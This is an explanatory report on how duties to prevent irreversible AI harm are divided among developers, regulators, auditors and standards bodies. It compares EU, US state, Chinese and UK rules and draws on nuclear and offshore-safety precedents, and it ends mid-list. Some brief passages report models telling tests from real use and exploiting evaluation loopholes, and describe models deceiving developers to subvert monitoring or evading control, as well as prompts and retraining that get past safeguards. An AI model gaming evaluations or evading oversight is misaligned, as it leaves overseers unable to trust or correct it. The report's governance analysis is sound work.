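# Who is responsible for preventing irreversible AI harm: how duties are divided among developers, regulators, auditors, standards bodies and international institutions

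## The duties, the actors and harm that cannot be undone

Irreversible AI harm is damage caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that no later action can repair. Assigning responsibility for preventing it means deciding which organisations must do what, and by when. The issue arises mainly with general-purpose models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and especially with the most capable of these, called frontier models. A small number of companies train frontier models, and many more build products on them. Governments regulate some of this work, outside firms check parts of it, and technical committees write the standards those firms use.

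*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Much of the harm in all three groups can be repaired. For example, a bank can refund a fraud victim, and a company can fix a faulty program. But some of the harm is irreversible, and then it matters a great deal who was responsible for what before it happened.

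### Six duties in the life of one model

The work of preventing irreversible AI harm divides into six duties. Classification means deciding which systems are dangerous enough to need special care. Design means building a system to be safe, and operation means running it safely day to day. Evidence means showing that the system is safe, and verification means checking that evidence. Correction means stopping, repairing or withdrawing a system that turns out to be unsafe. The example of an imagined model called Larch shows how these duties fit together.

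A developer plans to train an AI model, Larch, with more computing power than the company has ever used. Somebody has to start deciding whether Larch counts as a dangerous system before anyone knows what it can do. The usual solution is to use a proxy. The European Union (EU) presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such proxies quickly become outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, assumed that the duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

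Design begins at the same time, and some design decisions look like ordinary business decisions. The developer chooses what Larch learns from, which requests it should refuse and how to guard its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy of Larch. The developer also chooses whether customers will use Larch through the developer's own servers or download it. That choice largely determines whether anyone will be able to withdraw Larch if something later goes wrong.

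During training, the developer's staff test unfinished versions of the model. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to light tests at trigger points and to a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. They may define the trigger points by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access. The results can support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To verify the safety case, someone who did not build the model needs to read the argument, rerun some of the tests and look for what is missing.

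By this time the developer's engineers are probably already using Larch to write code, a practice called internal deployment, so operation starts before public release. After release, the developer and the deployer divide the work of operation. The developer runs the servers, watches for abuse and closes accounts. A deployer, such as a bank that builds Larch into its payments software, decides what Larch may access or change and who reviews its actions, though it knows little about Larch's training. The developer, in turn, knows little about the bank's software.

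Eight months later, a researcher finds a style of question that gets past Larch's refusals on dangerous pathogens. The developer can patch the model, restrict access or shut it down, and the bank has to cope with whichever the developer chooses. Somebody must notice the problem and somebody must decide what to do. Somebody must also hold the power to stop, which is the legal authority to halt a system's training, use or release. If customers have downloaded the weights or a thief has copied them, shutting down the servers stops only the developer's own copy.

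Actors may have to return to earlier duties. A patched Larch is a new design that needs new evidence, and a discovery made during operation can change the classification.

### Five kinds of actor

Developers and deployers, grouped here as one kind of actor, make AI systems and put them to use. Regulators are public bodies with legal authority to set conditions, demand information and punish breaches. Some government bodies have expertise but lack this authority. The experts behind the EU chapter praised the UK's AI Security Institute for its hiring of technical staff, but remarked that it has no regulation to enforce. Third-party auditors are organisations outside both the developer and the state that check a developer's claims or its compliance with rules. Standards bodies write the technical criteria, such as what counts as an adequate test of whether a model helps with weapons.

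International institutions are bodies that states create or support together. They vary widely in strength. The panel that advised Bengio and colleagues had nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but their review makes no policy recommendations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, sends inspectors to check nuclear material.

The list of duties does not determine who should hold them. A regulator could classify Larch, a standards body could define the threshold, or the developer could apply its own. Several actors can also share a duty, which makes it harder to say what any one of them is responsible for.

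### Having a task, answering for it and paying

Calling the developer "responsible" for Larch can mean that it has a task assigned in advance, such as running certain tests before release. It can mean that the developer must explain to a regulator, a court or the public why it acted as it did. Or it can mean that the developer must pay damages or be punished after harm has happened. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar division, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: role-responsibility, moral responsibility and legal liability. Hart's list also includes causal responsibility, which means only being one of the causes. It is fair to blame an actor or hold it liable only if it was a cause, but being a cause is not enough for either.

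Different people can be responsible in each of these senses. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Many people had tasks that affected the car's safety, and its safety driver had been negligent. But, as Porter and colleagues point out, she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures.

Preventing irreversible harm has to rely mainly on duties assigned in advance. Liability begins only after someone has been harmed, and compensation cannot bring back people who have died. The prospect of having to pay may still prevent harm, but only by leading a company to take precautions.

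Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, proportionate to the danger, achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Duties can easily fail these requirements. An engineer whose manager expects both a fixed launch date and an honest finding on safety has conflicting duties. A clerk at the bank who has half a second to catch a bad payment has an impossible task. No one can hand the duty to Larch either, because an AI system can carry out tasks but is not a legal person and, on the dominant philosophical view, not a moral agent. Legal and moral duties therefore stay with people and institutions.

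### The problem of many hands

Clear duties can still leave a gap in responsibility when many people contribute to one outcome. In the classic account, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone collectively, and he thought both distort the idea of responsibility.

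Suppose an attacker uses the bank's version of Larch to bring down a payments network. The developer had tested Larch, but without access to payment tools. An auditor had confirmed that the testers followed their own procedure. The bank had relied on the audit and given Larch broad permissions. A regulator had classified the bank's product as low-risk. Each of them can account for their own part, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the parts were safe in combination.

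A common excuse in such settings is that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and no one is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had no other sufficient act been present. A developer who releases a dangerous model because a rival was about to do the same is not excused under that rule.

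Even so, Thompson concedes that the damage from an organisational disaster can exceed the sum of the individual faults behind it. To prevent future disasters, he proposes that an organisation name particular people to monitor its structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when it makes disaster likely. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine because much of the best knowledge comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson admits that his remedy also adds to the number of people involved, though their responsibilities are more precisely defined.

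That advice is easiest to follow where one authority has power over all the actors. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress could appoint one commission to examine the FBI, the CIA and the aviation authorities together. It is much less clear who would appoint the overseer for a developer in one country, an auditor in another and a bank in a third. Porter and colleagues regard AI as an especially bad case of the problem of many hands.

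### What counts as irreversible

Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can realistically undo. With AI, its main forms include misuse that kills large numbers of people, for example through a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Another form is lasting loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it.

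Releasing dangerous model weights differs from the other irreversible harms because publishing a file does not itself injure anyone. It is irreversible because the developer can no longer withdraw a flawed model. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the think tank CFG, explains that once people have downloaded such a model, nobody can contain it, and others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same effect, without the benefits of openness.

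Irreversibility comes in degrees. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way, and that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precaution. It is more useful to ask what reversal would cost, and how bad the harm is if nobody can afford it. People can restore a lost forest at considerable expense, but they cannot restore lives. Sunstein also describes a second kind of irreversibility, in which the lost thing is so unlike anything that could replace it that a sum of money cannot accurately express the loss. This is a reason for caution when a calculation puts a number on mass death.

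*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) formally defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political, and gives the release of self-propagating code as an example. Its main theorem is less helpful because the conclusion nearly restates the assumptions. It assumes that AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources and only limited power to expand their own authority, and concludes that humans keep control. A simpler result in the same paper is more useful. If each of N independent actions has probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At one in a million per action, a million actions bring that chance to about 63%. A deployer who looks only at the error rate of single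 actions will miss this cumulative risk.

### Why irreversibility moves duties forward in time

When a mistake is easy to undo, it often makes sense to go ahead and fix what breaks. Suppose releasing Larch gains 10 units of value if the model is sound, but there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaw causes a loss of 400 units that nobody can undo, the expected value of releasing now is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.5. If the developer can withdraw a flawed Larch and limit the total loss to 20 units, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.

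The developer could also wait for a test that reveals the flaw. Delay cuts the gain from 10 to 8, but the developer never releases a flawed Larch, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 in both cases.

| | Flaw costs 400, no way back | Withdrawal possible for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −10.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait for the test | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the irreversible case. In both columns, it carries a 95% chance of losing 2, an average loss of 1.9. It also avoids the loss from the flaw, which averages 20 in the first column, where the harm is irreversible, and only 1 in the second. The two choices break even when the flaw causes a loss of 38. Between 38 and 190, immediate release still has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher one. Anyone who compares immediate release only with never releasing will therefore approve it when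 they should wait.

The argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or preserve it while its value was uncertain, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. Loggers can cut the forest later, but nobody can uncut it. Preserving it for now therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives it a compact form:

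option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. A decision-maker who will learn the truth can pick the better course in each case, while one who will not can only pick the course that is better on average. The first can never do worse, so the difference is never negative. This holds even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk. For the irreversible Larch, a developer who waits and learns can expect 7.6, and one who waits and learns nothing can expect at most 0, by keeping Larch off the market, so the option is worth 7.6.

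Economists have since argued over how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

There is nothing to gain from delay if nothing will be learned in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes explicit. The Larch example assumes a perfectly reliable test. If the test passes every sound model but catches only nine flaws in ten, waiting is worth 5.6. If it catches half of them, waiting is worth −2.4, and the developer would do better never to release. In this example, the value of delay comes from better evidence and independent verification. Perfect reliability is a demanding assumption, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing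 before release has become harder because models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

Somebody must also be able and willing to act on the result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from the investment literature that waiting counts as an option only if there is a credible right to choose later and a real decision still to make. If competition would push the developer to release Larch whatever the test showed, the test would only delay the release, and waiting would be worth 7.6 − 20 = −12.4, which is worse than releasing at once.

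Delay can also cause permanent damage. Sunstein stresses that irreversible losses may lie on every side of a decision, and the dispute over open weights is a good example. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere, and that they may be under-resourced defenders more than well-funded attackers. The paper's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43. Commey adds a penalty for open release because nobody can recall copied weights, but still finds that each of four policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, comes out best under some assumptions. Option value is a reason to give up some benefits for flexibility, but how much to give up depends on the possible losses on both sides.

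How to keep options open also depends on the actor. A developer usually does so by holding a model back. A regulator may need to act early, because releases go ahead while it waits for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues call this predicament an "evidence dilemma", since early action can entrench ineffective measures, while delay can leave society exposed.

The deadline for each duty is therefore the last moment when somebody can still prevent the harm, which is often before public release. For open weights, this is the upload. For a model that could do serious damage inside the developer's own systems, it is the start of internal deployment. Because a thief can copy weights as soon as they exist, a developer with poor security may have to settle the classification and finish much of the protective work before training ends. Prompt reporting after the harm may limit its spread, but it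 cannot make up for a missed deadline. The EU's code, for example, gives developers two days to report that a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP.

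## Who holds which duty under present law

As of December 2026, the European Union, China and California have binding rules in force for developers of general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and both take effect in January 2027. The UK and the US federal government test models mainly by agreement with their developers. The binding rules differ on which models need special care, but they mostly make the developer responsible for keeping those models safe.

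### Which models the rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, measured with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

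Suppose the imagined model Larch takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer will usually learn this well before training ends, because a large training run takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance (Recital 112 of the Act).

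The developer may argue that Larch is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate the claim, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A developer that disputes a designation has to wait six months and bring new reasons. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, provided that neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects.

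California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher, so Larch would fall outside both laws. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

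Neither state lets officials designate a model below the threshold. If tests showed that Larch could help a novice make a biological weapon, the EU's rules would apply to it, but the two state laws still would not. New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to the statute in a yearly report, but the first is not due until 2028.

China classifies AI services by audience. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. A chatbot with limited capabilities can therefore face stricter rules than a far more capable model with no public users. No UK or US federal statute classifies models in a comparable way.

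### What developers have to do

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article gives little guidance on how to do any of this.

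The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice details how signatories assess and manage systemic risks. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the steps. A signatory identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for each. It gathers information that does not depend on the particular model, for example from expert interviews, and runs evaluations that are at least state of the art. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and compares the result with its acceptance criteria. If the risk is too high, the signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

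The signatory writes those acceptance criteria itself, and must define tiers of risk and explain how it will use them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives an unredacted copy of the whole framework within five business days of its confirmation. But the code sets no pass mark, so two signatories could run the same tests on equally capable models, get the same results and reach opposite decisions about release while both following the code.

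The code is also voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to find another way to show that it complies.

New York requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. California requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Because a developer violates New York law if it breaches its own framework, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less.

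New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such prohibition. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, whereas California does protect whistleblowers.

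Illinois's SB 315, like the other two state laws, relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Starting in 2028, it also requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Chinese providers have pass marks to meet. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services, and a recommended national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a provider tests its model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. The risks on the committee's list mostly concern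 content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. There is no pass mark for help with weapons or for loss of control. A separate rule, in force since September 2025, requires providers to label AI-generated content. Labelling may reduce deception but does little about the irreversible harms.

### What the public and the regulator get to see

New York's law requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical,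 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

The company may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

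In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice send the AI Office a full report on each model. They need to publish a summary only where this would help others assess or reduce the risk. In China, providers submit their security assessments to the authorities as part of their filing.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's SB 53 relies on AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they have much of the relevant expertise. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

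Both arguments are reasonable as far as disclosure goes, but someone who reads only the developer's summary cannot tell which tests the developer left out. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Who can check the evidence

EU developers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a developer for breaches, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

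The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms of these evaluations. The Commission may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot study the tests and train the next version to pass them. Independent experts may do the work on the Commission's behalf. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared owners, managers and staff, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months.

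This is formally the strongest right to inspect frontier models in the jurisdictions compared here, but the Commission decides when to use it and is not required to examine models before release.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the developer's duties. The main change to supervision concerns finished products. The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, though a developer with all its engineers and servers on another continent will have few EU premises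 to enter. The Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate.

National authorities supervise most other AI products. Marcelin (2026) calls this arrangement a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The AI Office would therefore supervise Larch and the developer's own chatbot, while a national authority would supervise the payments software the bank built on Larch. If the bank believes Larch's developer has broken the rules, it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

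New York and California have no equivalent of the Commission's evaluations. New York's office, which sits inside the Department of Financial Services, receives incident reports, keeps a public list of large developers and can write rules requiring further disclosure. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement need only cover details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is more like registration than licensing.

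The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. When the department gave the centre its present name in June 2025, it called the centre the industry's main point of contact for testing and told it to work through voluntary agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly relies on developers' consent. It has tested many frontier models, but no statute lets it demand access or stop a release. In China, by contrast, the Cyberspace Administration leads enforcement and reviews the assessment that a provider files. It issued the 2023 measures jointly with six other government bodies.

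The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws, a step known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and calling for a legislative proposal to pre-empt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the three frontier laws were still standing in late 2026. New York's law lets the office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, the US would lose its only statutes that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

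### European standards and their delays

Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure.

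CEN and CENELEC missed that date. The Digital Omnibus cites late standards, and the late creation of national authorities, as reasons to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Companies will therefore be free for up to 16 months of duties that legislators had already agreed. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing, but the Omnibus lists these among the late documents too.

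The request to CEN and CENELEC did not cover general-purpose models, so the code of practice serves in place of a harmonised standard until one exists. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Omnibus confirms that, unlike a harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the code general legal force through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

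### Reporting incidents and paying penalties

Reporting deadlines differ widely.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including copying of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| | A person's death | 10 days | AI Office |
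| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, that report goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its internal investigation. A note on the legal news site JD Supra confirms California's deadlines. China has no separate deadline for frontier models, but its general cybersecurity rules require reports of larger incidents within hours.

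The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. In New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California's definition is the same. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that both laws cover, the theft would be irreversible, but neither state would require a report until somebody was hurt. A signatory of the EU code would have five days to report the breach itself. Both states can, however, require a report before anyone is harmed if a model deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

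The state penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. New York's main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. Private citizens cannot sue under the New York law.

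### Where the law leaves gaps

The table shows who holds each of the six duties. The last two rows cover questions that concern more than one duty. The column for California and New York also broadly describes Illinois law, except on audits.

| | EU | California and New York | US federal | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Developer notifies, Commission decides | Fixed by statute | None | None | By public reach of the service |
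| Design | Developer | Developer | No specific duty | No specific duty | Provider, to state standards |
| Operation | Developer, with separate duties for deployers | Developer | No specific duty | No specific duty | Provider |
| Evidence | Developer reports to AI Office | Developer publishes summaries | Voluntary | Voluntary | Provider files assessment |
| Verification | AI Office may evaluate | No routine testing by the state | CAISI, by agreement | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Cyberspace Administration reviews filing |
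| Correction | Developer, and Commission may intervene | Developer reports, no express duty to repair | No specific duty | No specific duty | Provider must stop and correct unlawful output |
| Limit of acceptable risk | Developer | Developer | None | None | State, for content only |
| Internal deployment | Partly covered | Summary every three months | None | None | Outside the 2023 measures |

Developers hold the duties of design, operation and evidence wherever those duties exist. In the EU and the two states, they also decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. State officials can punish a developer for breaking its promises, but they have little legal basis for objecting that the promises are too weak. The Commission is better placed to object, because the Act itself, rather than the developer's framework, imposes the duty to mitigate systemic risk. But the Act doesn't define a tolerable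 level of risk either, so the Commission would have to argue each case with the developer, which knows the model best.

EU law is least settled on internal deployment. The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and a model used only inside the company may never reach that market. The preamble excludes models in research and development before their release, but it also provides that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. A developer could therefore find support in the text for claiming an exemption, and the AI Office could find support for denying it.

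The two states have clearer rules on internal use, but they may learn about it late. New York defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a transparency report. The developer's framework must still cover risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments every three months unless they agree on another schedule. California has a similar rule. If a company started using a new model internally in early January, the state might not read about it until April, too late to prevent damage the model could do in its first week.

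Present law also provides few ways to correct a model after release. A developer in New York that reported a critical incident on time but left the model running would meet its reporting duty, though it might breach its own framework. In the EU, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot retrieve weights that others have downloaded. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries led by researchers at Chinese and British institutions, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

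## The case for placing prime responsibility on developers

Present law leaves developers with most of the work of keeping frontier models safe. Some people would go further and give them prime responsibility. Under this arrangement, one named actor answers for safety and cannot pass the duty on, however many others check its work. A regulator could still test Larch and an auditor could review the tests, but their approval would not excuse the developer if Larch then caused a disaster.

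Much of the argument is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. Larch's developer chose the training data, watched the model learn and saw both good and bad test results. An inspector who visits for two weeks sees a small part of this, mostly what the developer shows. The developer can also act on what it finds. If Larch gives dangerous answers about pathogens, its developer can retrain it or hold it back, while a bank that uses Larch can do little except stop using it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add that one model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard in the model can reduce many risks at once. They think measures by deployers or users would come too late, or be too small, to prevent the worst harms.

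Prime responsibility also stops a developer from using a certificate to escape blame. If official approval did remove blame, the developer's cheapest course would be to do only what satisfied the inspector. It would have little reason to look for dangers missing from the inspector's checklist, and some reason to avoid looking for them.

### The rule in nuclear law

Nuclear safety has a clear version of this rule. In 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its *Fundamental Safety Principles*, which eight other international bodies sponsor. Principle 1 places prime responsibility for safety on the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity that creates radiation risks. For a power plant, this is normally the company that holds the licence. The company cannot delegate this responsibility, which includes training staff, setting procedures, verifying the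 quality of the design and controlling radioactive material and waste. Principle 2 makes the state responsible for creating and maintaining a legal framework with an independent regulator.

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a 1994 treaty, requires each member state to ensure that prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation rests with the licence holder, and to take steps to ensure that the licence holder meets it (Article 9). Those steps include suspending, changing or revoking licences (Article 7). Each state must also have a regulator with enough authority, expertise, money and staff, and keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy (Article 8).

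The Convention defines a licence as the regulator's authorisation "to have the responsibility" for activities such as designing or operating an installation, so a company receives permission and responsibility together. The responsible company is also easy to identify. The UK government, for example, reports that two companies hold the site licences for all of the country's installations under the Convention. Although the licence holder has prime responsibility, the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* describes each state as fully responsible for the safety of its nuclear facilities, even when it receives outside advice.

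The nuclear industry's rule of prime responsibility needs some adjustment before it fits AI. In nuclear power, that responsibility falls on the operator, which is often not the company that designed the reactor. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is both designer and operator, so the comparison works well. If customers can download the model, there may be thousands of operators, and the developer controls none of them. Supporters of the rule can reply that the developer chose to publish the weights, and that this was the last point at which anyone could have prevented the harm.

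The larger difference is that none of the frontier AI laws in the EU or the US states requires a safety licence before a company trains or releases a model. A government that told developers they were responsible but could not suspend anything would be applying only half of Article 9.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

The offshore oil industry reached a similar arrangement after the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Piper Alpha was a platform in the British sector of the North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. When another pump failed, the night shift started this one without knowing the valve was missing, and gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into pipelines connected to Piper Alpha, which fed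 the fire.

A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in his 1990 report that such inspections were too superficial to show whether the platform was safe. He also criticised Occidental's managers for assuming too readily that each shift was learning from the work permits what the others had taken apart. British rules at the time were largely prescriptive: they specified equipment and procedures in detail, and inspectors checked for them. A platform could meet all of these requirements even if its night shift did not know which pump was safe to start.

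Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The central one was for each operator to write a safety case for its installation. Regulations of 1992 prohibited operators from running an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case, though existing platforms had time to comply. The government also took offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which had been both promoting and regulating oil production.

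A safety case of this kind works as follows:

1. The operator describes the installation and how it intends to run it.
2. The operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, and estimates how likely and how severe each accident would be.
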